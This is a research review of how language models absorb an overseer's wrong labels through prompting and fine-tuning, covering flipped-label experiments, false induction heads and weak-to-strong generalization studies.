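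### Can small models flip their labels?

The subtitle of *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* states that small language models cannot flip their labels. The study gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights up to eight flipped examples, and it reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. But the rate would be zero whatever the models did, because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ.

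The accuracies in the study's appendix are more informative. These are the results on film reviews, in percent, scored against the correct labels:

| Model | No examples | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
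| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama gave the reversed answer 63% of the time, even though the prompt also contained an instruction to classify the sentiment. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, reversed its answers less often with 32 examples, so model size can't fully explain the difference. The smaller Gemma's accuracy was only 9 points lower than with correct examples. Accuracy was still falling at eight examples for all the models, so it is hard to say what any of them cannot do.

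Other recent results are mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes models with little more than a billion weights, some of which replace attention partly or wholly with another mechanism. All of these models learned flipped labels on one group of tasks, and the attention-based ones gained the most from more examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, models struggled badly when they were only prompted and learned the reversal much better when they were fine-tuned. Whether a prompt can flip a model's answers seems to depend on the task and the model family as well as on size.

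### The number of wrong examples and their position

Wrong labels generally reduce accuracy more when the prompt contains more of them. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave GPT-J between 0 and 40 examples. The labels were either all correct or all shifted consistently to a different class, which for two classes means flipping them. On most of their datasets, the gap in accuracy between the two conditions widened as they added examples, and at 40 examples it averaged 28 points. The average gap was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 when half of them were correct. GPT-J was copying the pattern as well as making other errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it was twice as likely at 40 examples as at the start to choose the particular wrong label that the examples implied.

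A model's answers can change suddenly as a prompt gains more examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit an unusual persona, such as a psychopathic one. The model's behaviour changed slowly at first, sped up once the persona's answer became about as likely as the usual one, then levelled off. Its behaviour followed the same pattern with flipped labels on financial news, but the change took substantially more examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model began to match the personas after only a few examples. A model that seems resistant in a test with a short prompt may therefore change its answers when given more examples.

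An overseer who keeps prompts short to guard against wrong labels also loses the benefit of additional correct ones. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that accuracy kept rising with thousands of examples on many datasets that have many possible labels.

Random errors do less harm, up to a point. Kossen and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels on film reviews with random ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 immediately became less confident, but its accuracy held roughly steady until about 60% of the labels were random, and so about 30% were wrong.

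Wrong labels do more harm when the model is smaller and the prompt is shorter. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Son and colleagues (2024) randomly corrupted the labels in a set of examples, then prompted the model with the ten examples most similar to each new text. Mistral-7B's accuracy at identifying hateful tweets fell from 74.6% with clean labels to 67.5% when a fifth were wrong and 57.5% when two fifths were. Another way of picking examples gave lower accuracy that changed less as more labels were corrupted, because it retrieved mostly harmless tweets.

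Kang and colleagues also trained a small model to read the ten examples together and correct their labels. With the corrected labels, GPT-Neo's accuracy on the tweets stayed at 64% even when half the original labels were wrong, compared with 50% without correction. Training the correcting model required trustworthy labels for 900 tweets, a tenth of the training set, and an overseer may not have such labels.

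To test whether models weigh all examples equally, Kossen and colleagues put equal numbers of correct and flipped examples in one prompt and varied the order. Predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. In another test, they included the question being asked, already answered, among ten examples. One copy didn't always determine the model's answer, but four copies with the same label did, even when the label was wrong. An overseer who repeats the same mistake about the same claim may therefore do more harm than one who makes several unrelated mistakes.

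The strongest effect of position comes from Liu's prompts in which every example has the label "cat". In the two-animal version of the task, six base models named at most 12% of the dogs correctly, compared with 51–86% when the prompt had equal numbers of both labels. Doubling the number of examples to 16 didn't help the one model Liu tried it on. One correct "dog" example in the final position raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, while the same example in the first position had no effect. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was still 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and fell to zero when all eight were.

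These prompts differ from those with flipped labels because they never show the right answer as an option. They are also easy to produce by accident. An overseer who happens to pick eight claims with the verdict "True" could make it very hard for the model to answer "False". The usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for one instruction-tuned Llama model. Liu recommends ending the prompt with a correct example that has a different label.

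### Reading an answer before the last layer

A model that repeats a wrong label may have failed to work out the right answer, or may have worked it out and then replaced it. Halawi and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by examining what a model would answer partway through its computation. They used 14 classification datasets and eleven models with up to 20 billion weights, three of them instruction-tuned.

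Their method, the logit lens, makes use of the way a transformer builds up its output. At the position where the answer will appear, the network keeps a running vector, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the network rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that turns it into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two steps early, to the vector $h_\ell$ that exists after layer $\ell$:

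$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens can show at which layer a model starts to favour the wrong answer. For example, if a prompt lists claims with reversed verdicts and ends with the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, one can compare the scores of "True" and "False" after each layer. Unlike the probes that Mallen and colleagues fitted, the logit lens requires no training and no correct labels. It is also a stricter test, because it finds an answer only if that answer is already in the form from which the network produces its output, whereas a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

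Over the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. In the later layers, it kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. In each model, this split came at nearly the same depth on almost every dataset. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where it happens the critical layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and in Llama-2-7B between layers 13 and 17.

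If the late layers cause the drop in accuracy, removing them should raise it. The table below gives average accuracy in percent for three models, with and without the layers after the split. The scores are corrected for any general tendency to favour one label.

| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
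|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", because the model does better if it stops partway through its layers. The effect is large in GPT-J, modest in GPT2-XL and within the margin of error in GPT-NeoX, at least when one removes the same layers for every dataset. Even in GPT-J, stopping early recovers only about 10 of the 28 points the model loses when its examples have wrong labels instead of correct ones.

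### The attention heads that copy false labels

The attention step in each layer is divided among several attention heads. In GPT-J, the harm from wrong labels came from late heads that attend to the examples in the prompt. Switching off only these late heads raised accuracy with wrong labels to 47.6%, almost the same as with the late layers removed entirely. Switching off only the feed-forward steps left it at 38.0%.

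They then searched for the individual attention heads responsible. They expected such a head to attend to the labels in the examples, mainly those of examples from the same class as the new text, and to make those labels more likely as the answer. They used a toy dataset in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. If the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", such a head will attend to those three labels when the model reaches "beet", and make "sport" a more likely answer.

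The first two properties go into a score for each head. With $A_i$ as the attention that the head pays to the $i$-th label and $L$ as the number of possible labels, the score is

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{same class}} A_i \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{other classes}} A_i .$$

Heads in the early layers scored low, and high scores began to appear around the critical layers, where the accuracies diverge. The researchers picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, and checked the third property. These five raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was about zero.

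Setting the output of these five heads to zero closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and incorrect prompts, averaged over the 14 datasets, with very little loss when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads did almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the five heads using only the toy dataset, so the same few heads must carry false labels across many kinds of task. They called these heads false induction heads, after induction heads, which other researchers had found continue repeated patterns in text.

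### A wrong answer over a better one

So a model can repeat an overseer's error even when a better answer can be read from inside it. Halawi and colleagues tested whether flipped labels merely teach the model a new code, in which "positive" means negative, so that there is no error to repeat. They used "A" and "B" as labels for film reviews. If the model were only learning a code, the middle layers should behave the same way with these labels as with flipped ones. But stopping early gave better-than-chance accuracy with real label words and not with "A" and "B". The middle layers still used the model's knowledge of what the words mean, before the examples overrode it.

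Liu found the same sequence in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B and also made a more precise intervention in Pythia-1B. After eight "cat" examples, Pythia-1B gave the correct answer "dog" a probability of 0.048. When Liu replaced the attention outputs in three of its sixteen layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels, the probability rose to 0.431, close to the balanced prompt's 0.443. Replacing the outputs of just four attention heads produced most of the increase.

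Switching heads off worked less well in Pythia than in GPT-J. When Liu zeroed the heads that contributed most to the wrong answer, Pythia still didn't recover, and it got worse with balanced labels. Other heads apparently had the same effect, and the removed heads had also been useful for correct labels. The replacement method works, but it requires a prompt with good labels to copy from, and an overseer with unreliable labels may not be able to write one.

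Stopping the model's computation early requires less of an overseer. Because the critical layers hardly vary from task to task, the overseer might locate them using questions with known answers, then read the model's judgement at that depth on questions with doubtful labels. The evidence for this comes from classification tasks and from models far smaller than the strongest ones of 2026.

It also comes mainly from prompts in which every label is wrong. Halawi and colleagues argue that this resembles real mistakes, since people often err consistently, like an inexperienced programmer who always uses the wrong name for a function. But an overseer with a misconception gets only some labels wrong. In the closest condition they tested, half the labels were wrong, and removing the five heads closed only 15% of the gap.

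## How much of an overseer's error does fine-tuning absorb?

Fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing its overseer's labels, including the errors, and the effect stays in the weights. Fine-tuned models still usually end up more accurate than the overseer who labelled their data, by an amount that depends on the task and the kind of error.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to know what would happen when people supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the person:

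1. They fine-tuned the small model on gold labels from one part of a dataset, then had it label another part. This model is the overseer.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the overseer's labels.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find out how well it could do with correct supervision.

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. In the language tasks, the weak labels were probabilities, such as 0.7 for "True", so the student also received the overseer's level of confidence.

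The results of plain fine-tuning differed a lot between the three families of tasks:

| Tasks | What the student predicts | Passes through the data | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Which of two labels is correct | 2 | Above 20% even with very weak overseers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | 5 | Near zero with the weakest overseers, up to 40% or more when overseer and student are close in size |
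| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers a person preferred | 1 | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less in chess, so a more capable student doesn't always make better use of the same labels. Burns and colleagues do not know why reward modelling went so badly. It is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, which uses reward models that predict human preferences to decide which answers to reinforce.

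A PGR near zero can also hide a drop in performance. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students with very weak overseers did worse after fine-tuning than before. PGR doesn't show this drop because it leaves out the model's performance before fine-tuning.

### Signs that students copy errors

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in a statistical model of the problem, that training on biased weak labels does not lead to the correct answer, no matter how many labels there are. In the same study, GPT-3.5-Turbo did not improve at mathematical reasoning from weak models' solutions.

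Burns and colleagues observed students learning to copy the overseer's errors during training. When the student was much larger than the overseer, its accuracy on gold labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it can't have been memorising particular examples, as in ordinary overfitting, and must have been learning something general about how the overseer goes wrong. Stopping training when accuracy on gold labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks.

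Another sign is how often the student gives the same answer as the overseer. Let $w$ be the overseer's accuracy, $s$ the student's accuracy and $a$ the share of questions on which they agree. In a task with two possible answers, the share of questions that both get wrong is

$$c = \frac{a + (1 - w) - s}{2}.$$

Suppose the overseer is right on 70% of claims, the student is right on 80%, and they agree on 78%. Then $c$, the share of claims that both get wrong, is 14%, so the student repeats nearly half of the overseer's errors. A student that repeated none of the overseer's errors could agree with it on at most 70% of claims. Burns and colleagues found that in all three families of tasks, agreement was often noticeably higher than the overseer's accuracy, so the students were copying some of the errors.

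### Larger students copy fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the overseer less often, and the difference was clearest on the questions that the overseer got wrong. One might expect larger students to copy the overseer more, since they have more capacity to fit any pattern in the labels.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offers an explanation based on prior probabilities. The labels are better evidence for the overseer's flawed rule than for the truth, because the flawed rule predicts more of them. But a pretrained model may start with such a strong prior in favour of the truth that a limited amount of training doesn't overcome it.

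This protection may not extend to human overseers. A language model probably learns little in pretraining about how a smaller language model makes mistakes, but it is trained on a lot of text containing people's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic. As an extreme test, they made the overseer easy to imitate by adding its verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR on the language tasks dropped from about 20% to 0.2%. The students had the same knowledge as before, but copying the verdict was now the easiest way to fit the labels.

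### What a probe finds after fine-tuning

A student that copies an error may still hold the knowledge to avoid it. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, fitted to the model's final activations, and compared them with full fine-tuning. The figures are averages over a subset of the language tasks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the untouched base model | 72% |
| Probe on the model after fine-tuning on weak labels | 78% |
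| Fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels | 82% |

Both probes were trained on gold labels, so the 6-point difference between them must come from the fine-tuning on weak labels. The second probe closed 60% of the gap between the first probe and full training on gold labels, but it should have done worse than the first if that fine-tuning had erased the model's knowledge of the tasks. It was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the activations contained correct information that was missing from those answers.

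But a linear probe can detect only information stored in a simple form, so fine-tuning could have made some knowledge easier to read while destroying other knowledge stored in a more complicated form. The result is also an average, and it covers only what the model knew about the tasks in the training data.

Other evidence suggests that wrong answers in the training data have little effect on much of the network. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models trained on clean data with copies trained on data with up to 40% wrong answers. In most cases, the early layers of both represented the test examples in nearly the same way. The differences were larger in the later layers, which hold more task-specific information. Halawi and colleagues found that false labels in a prompt also take effect in roughly these later layers.

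### Replication on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect the GPT-4 family, so EleutherAI repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. The overseer was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. EleutherAI trained for three passes using LoRA and measured performance with a ranking score instead of accuracy. All the models were nearly perfect on four of the 25 datasets, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

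EleutherAI's standard set-up added a term to the loss that encourages confident answers, so these results don't come from plain fine-tuning alone. But the term made little difference at this scale. It helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, and the average improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The researchers also had the student relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this didn't consistently help. They suggest that plain fine-tuning may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That is possible, but failed attempts to improve a method are weak evidence that it can't be improved.

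EleutherAI also fitted probes to the Llama model without fine-tuning it, using only weak labels, as an overseer without gold labels would have to. The probes occasionally beat the fine-tuned student, but they did poorly on many datasets, and some had extremely low PGRs. This test doesn't rule out the method Burns and colleagues proposed, which fine-tunes the model on weak labels before fitting the probe.

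### What pretraining contributes

If fine-tuning on weak labels works by drawing out existing knowledge, it should fail on a model that has not yet acquired that knowledge. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different points in pretraining. The overseers were versions of the same models with about a billion weights, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would judge more helpful or more harmless.

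Students fine-tuned from early pretraining checkpoints, including about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, were no more accurate than their overseers. Students from later checkpoints were, and their accuracy rose with further pretraining before levelling off. How easily a linear probe could read the relevant concept from a checkpoint was a good predictor of the student's performance after fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, it explained about 90% of the variation in performance and was a better predictor than the checkpoint's general skill at predicting text.

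The researchers trained only a small output layer on top of each frozen model. Training on the labels could therefore select from what the network had learned in pretraining but couldn't alter it. The experiment is a clean test of elicitation, but it doesn't show what full fine-tuning does to stored knowledge.

Yao and colleagues also derive a limit on what the student can reach, in a simplified mathematical model. After long training, the bound on the squared distance between the student and the truth approaches

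$$D_\infty = \frac{7\,\delta\, G}{\mu} + \frac{2\,\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the training steps, $G$ measures the random variation between examples, $\mu$ measures how strongly the training pulls the student towards the truth, and $\phi$ is a bound on the overseer's systematic bias. Smaller steps reduce the first term. The second term depends on the bias and remains however carefully one trains. This agrees with the levelling-off in the experiments, although the theory represents pretraining by a much simpler statistical procedure.

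*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise attributes the student's advantage to training that draws out features the student learned in pretraining. It notes that full fine-tuning, which can also change those features, performs better than training only an output layer.

### GPT-4o with known shares of wrong answers

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the number of errors depends on how good the overseer is. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) instead set the number themselves in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model that had already been trained extensively after pretraining, to give free-text answers to questions about coding, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, between 10% and 90% of them wrong, and the model saw each example once. Another language model graded its answers to about 100 new questions in each field.

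The table gives the percentage of answers graded poor or dangerous after training on obviously wrong examples:

| Wrong examples | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

According to the paper's abstract, serious harm starts at 10–25% wrong data, but according to its results section, the effect at that level is insignificant. The table's figures for bad answers support the results section. The evidence for harm at 10% is the drop in excellent answers. After fine-tuning with 10% wrong examples, GPT-4o's excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law.

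But the wrong examples probably didn't cause most of that drop. With 50% wrong examples, the figures were 17 and 6, close to those with 10%. If errors were the main cause, five times as many should have caused a much larger drop. The fine-tuning itself may have been responsible, for example by teaching GPT-4o to write in the plainer style of the training answers. Ouyang and colleagues could have checked this by fine-tuning a model on entirely correct examples, but they used GPT-4o without fine-tuning as their 100% correct case. Their results therefore show that fine-tuning an already excellent model can make it worse, but not that 10% wrong data is harmful.

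The steep rise in bad answers above 50% is easier to explain, because the model gave its most probable answer each time instead of sampling at random. That answer will tend to be correct as long as most examples are correct, for the same reason that random errors on 30% of claims need not change a model's verdicts. A user who samples at random might get wrong answers more often.

Subtle errors did less measurable damage than obvious ones. When three quarters of the finance examples were subtly wrong, 6% of the model's answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 57% when the errors were obvious. The subtly wrong examples may have taught the model fewer falsehoods, or the grader may have missed some of the model's mistakes.

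Large shares of wrong data also affected answers on other subjects. After training on financial advice of which 90% was subtly wrong, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 39% of a set of questions unrelated to finance. It gave none when half or less of the data was wrong.

### Why the thresholds disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as harm. Burns and colleagues count fine-tuning as a success if the student beats its overseer, while Ouyang and colleagues count it as a failure if the model does worse than it did before training. The second standard is stricter when a model already performs well, and some of the chess students would fail it too. GPT-4o scored at least 96% in every field before training, so fine-tuning could draw out little more knowledge but could lower its scores a lot.

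The type of error also matters. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a small model (395 million weights) to choose among fixed options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. They made four passes through 2,818 examples. Random errors in 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Random errors in 20% lowered it by 3.4 points, and random errors in 40% lowered it by 8.7.

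Khan and Misri then corrupted 20% of the labels by replacing each with the option that models most often confuse with it. Questions about logging in, for example, were labeled as questions about passwords. This lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. They ran each condition only once, and they chose the confusable options using the test questions, which may exaggerate the difference.

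The same study gives a rough measure of how much pretraining protects a model. With 20% random errors, a word-counting classifier with no pretraining lost 6.9 points, about twice as much as the pretrained model. With patterned errors, which a model could learn, the classifier lost 10.1 points and the pretrained model lost 7.4, so pretraining helped less.

Burns and colleagues compared error types in a more controlled way, by training simple classifiers on a language model's activations for science questions. Some overseers could use only part of the activations, so a student that could use all of them could reproduce their errors exactly. These students were barely more accurate than their overseers. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random to match the overseers' accuracy, the students were much more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

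Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, express this idea mathematically for a student that can represent only some functions of its input. Split the overseer's error into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it can't, and let $f_{\text{out}}$ be the part of the truth that it can't represent. The average squared errors are then

$$\text{overseer: } \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student: } \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert f_{\text{out}}\rVert^2.$$

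The student inherits $e_{\text{in}}$ in full and filters out $e_{\text{out}}$. It beats the overseer if $e_{\text{out}}$ is larger than the part of the truth it can't represent. An overseer's accuracy doesn't determine how much error the student will absorb. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of overseers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

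A large language model can represent almost any error, so the errors it absorbs are probably limited by what it learns in the training it gets. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result in terms of what is learned, again for a linear model. The student copies the overseer's error in full in the directions it has learned and suppresses it elsewhere. The errors most likely to survive may be those the student and overseer share. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, points out that random errors leave the best solution unchanged even at substantial rates, but errors concentrated where the model is already wrong reinforce its mistakes.

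The number of passes through the data probably matters too. A model has to see an example repeatedly to memorise a random error, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier research in which networks learned the correct pattern first and memorised wrong labels later. A systematic error can do harm within a single pass, as it did in reward modelling. In theory, the amount of data also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) identifies one case in which the student beats its overseer only if the number of weak labels is within a certain range, and another in which more labels help, provided the student is large enough. None of these studies varied the number of passes while keeping the errors the same, so we don't know how much of the disagreement it explains.

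The last difference is between choosing a label and writing free text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* is useful here because it trains the same models on both. For sentiment, the wrong label was the opposite one. For question answering and translation, it was an answer or a sentence taken from another example. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and, for the other tasks, scores out of 100 for overlap with the correct text:

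| Task and model | All correct | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Question answering, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

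Some scores rise again as the errors increase, so individual runs evidently vary a lot. Translation scores hardly fell, even when 40% of the examples were wrong. Random wrong translations have nothing in common, so a model can't learn a rule from them. But in a task with two labels, every wrong label points to the same alternative, so with 40% of the examples wrong, the correct answer has a majority of only 60% to 40%.

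Free text is therefore not inherently more fragile. The wrong answers in the GPT-4o study were also free text, but they shared a pattern of confidently giving bad advice. A model can learn to do that in general, which may be why the damage spread to unrelated questions once most of the training data was wrong.

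## Which method does better when both get the same wrong labels?

Existing results for prompting and fine-tuning come from different models, tasks and kinds of error, so they aren't directly comparable. Few studies give both methods the same labels, and most of those that do give one method an advantage that has little to do with wrong labels.

### The same sixteen examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, came closest to an even comparison. They put 16 labelled examples in a model's prompt, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the same 16 examples and tested that copy with no examples in the prompt. They did this with GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on six datasets. Three of the datasets have two labels (two sets of film reviews and one of inference between sentences), and the others have three to six labels.

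The researchers corrupted between none and all of the labels, replacing each with a different label picked at random. They repeated every run with five random seeds and searched for good fine-tuning settings on each dataset. These are the average F1 scores, out of 100:

| Model and method | All correct | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.9 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
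| GPT-2 Large, prompted | 37.9 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 45.6 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, prompted | 40.0 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 44.8 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| GPT-J, prompted | 47.3 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

Wang and colleagues summarised each row by the slope of a straight line, as Yoo and colleagues had done. When the labels went from all correct to all wrong, GPT-2 Large lost about 17 points with fine-tuning and about 9 with in-context learning. The losses were 17 and 8 for GPT-2 XL, and 20 and 19 for GPT-J. Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is less sensitive to wrong labels than fine-tuning. This is true of all three models, but the difference is only about one point for GPT-J, the largest.

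A method can also have a small loss and still score poorly. With a quarter of the labels wrong, about what one might expect from a mediocre overseer, the two methods scored within about 3 points of each other in every model, with standard deviations of 8 to 19 points.

The scores are low even when every label is correct, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. On the tasks with two labels, the fine-tuned models scored 47 to 52 with correct labels, while random guessing would score about 50. When half the labels were wrong, and so carried no information, the fine-tuned models scored only 2 to 5 points less. Sixteen examples evidently weren't enough for fine-tuning to bring out what these models knew about film reviews. Prompting did little better, at 46 to 54. We can therefore learn almost nothing from half of the datasets about how either method handles wrong labels.

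The tasks with more possible labels are more informative. Random guessing would score roughly 25 on them. Fine-tuning reached about 42 in all three models with correct labels and fell to about 13 with wrong ones. Prompted GPT-2 Large fell only from 22 to 18, but it did no better than guessing even with correct labels, so it had little accuracy to lose. In GPT-J, where both methods worked, fine-tuning led by about 2 points when at most a quarter of the labels were wrong, and prompting led when half or more were. An overseer whose labels are mostly right would have had no reason to prefer prompting.

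Wang and colleagues changed the prompt format between models, so their results for three model sizes don't clearly show that sensitivity grows with size. They separated the examples with spaces for both GPT-2 models and with line breaks for GPT-J. The jump in GPT-J's sensitivity could come partly from the line breaks, which might have made it easier to pick up which label went with which text. A trend with size would still fit the finding by Shi and colleagues that larger models lose more from noise in a prompt.

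They also measured how much the models attended to the labels in prompts with five film reviews. As the share of wrong labels changed, GPT-J's attention varied more than that of the smaller models, which they take as a sign that larger models can distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. However, the attention ratio didn't move steadily in one direction. It rose from 0.370 with five correct labels to 0.428 with three, then dropped to 0.297 with two.

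### Labels that are nearly all the same

The same study also varied how evenly the examples were divided among the labels. All the labels were correct, but the result matters for overseers who make one-sided mistakes, such as marking almost every claim "True". In the most uneven condition, the two-label tasks had about fifteen examples of the more common label for every one of the rarer label.

Lopsided examples hurt fine-tuning much more than prompting. Between the most balanced and the most lopsided examples, fine-tuned GPT-J's average score fell from 49.9 to 35.3, while prompted GPT-J's fell from 50.6 to 45.9. On the two-label tasks, the fine-tuned models scored only 34 to 36 with the most lopsided examples. They had most likely learned to give the same answer every time, which would score 33.

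Wang and colleagues conclude that label imbalance matters little to in-context learning, but when every example in Liu's prompts had the same label, accuracy fell by 64 to 100 points. The two findings are compatible if a single example of the rarer label is often enough for the model to keep giving that answer, as it was when Liu put one at the end of the prompt. So prompting has an advantage over fine-tuning on imbalanced labels, but the advantage depends on having at least one example of the rarer label, which an overseer who marks everything "True" won't supply.

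### Five weak labels in a prompt

Burns and colleagues compared the methods in much more capable models, as a side experiment in their work on fine-tuning student models on a weaker model's labels. For seven of the language tasks, they prompted the students with five examples labelled by the weaker model. Smaller students did poorly with these prompts and much better with fine-tuning. For the largest students, prompting worked about as well as plain fine-tuning and sometimes better.

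The students did worse with weak labels in the prompt than with gold ones, and better when the labels came from a stronger overseer, so they were not simply ignoring the labels. Fine-tuning generally still did better than prompting when Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the overseer.

Prompting improved with model size in the same way when the labels were correct. With five gold labels, it was far behind fine-tuning in most models but competitive with it on many tasks in the largest. Prompting may therefore have succeeded with weak labels because the largest models needed less help with these tasks, not because it filtered out errors. This also resolves an apparent conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, where GPT-J was the best prompted model but lost the most from wrong labels.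 A larger model can lose more points than a smaller one and still finish ahead because it started higher.

### Labels from human annotators

In both those studies, the errors came from a random number generator or a small model, but Wen and colleagues used labels from people. Their first case is Alpaca, a dataset in which annotators choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. Each training pair has one person's label, while the test labels come from a majority vote among four people.

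A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model was right about 50% of the time with no examples, which is chance. It reached 65.5% when fine-tuned on the human labels and 68.0% when fine-tuned on its own labels, a difference of 2.5 points. Wen and colleagues also tested many-shot prompting, with the 160 Alpaca examples they could fit in the prompt, but they published those results only as a chart.

That loss of a couple of points on Alpaca reflects only the errors in the human labels that come from one annotator's slips and quirks. The test labels also come from annotators, so a mistake that most people make counts as a correct answer. If three of the four annotators prefer a response that sounds confident but is wrong, a model that learns the same preference is scored as correct.

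The dataset for the blog-post task records each author's gender, so the annotators' labels can be checked. Five annotators labelled 48 training pairs and were right 53.8% of the time, barely above chance. When Wen and colleagues prompted a model with these human-labelled pairs, it fell short of the 80.5% it reached when they fine-tuned it on gold labels. If the model had used the examples only to identify the task, as Min and colleagues had suggested in 2022, it should have been able to ignore the annotators' labels and use its own skill.

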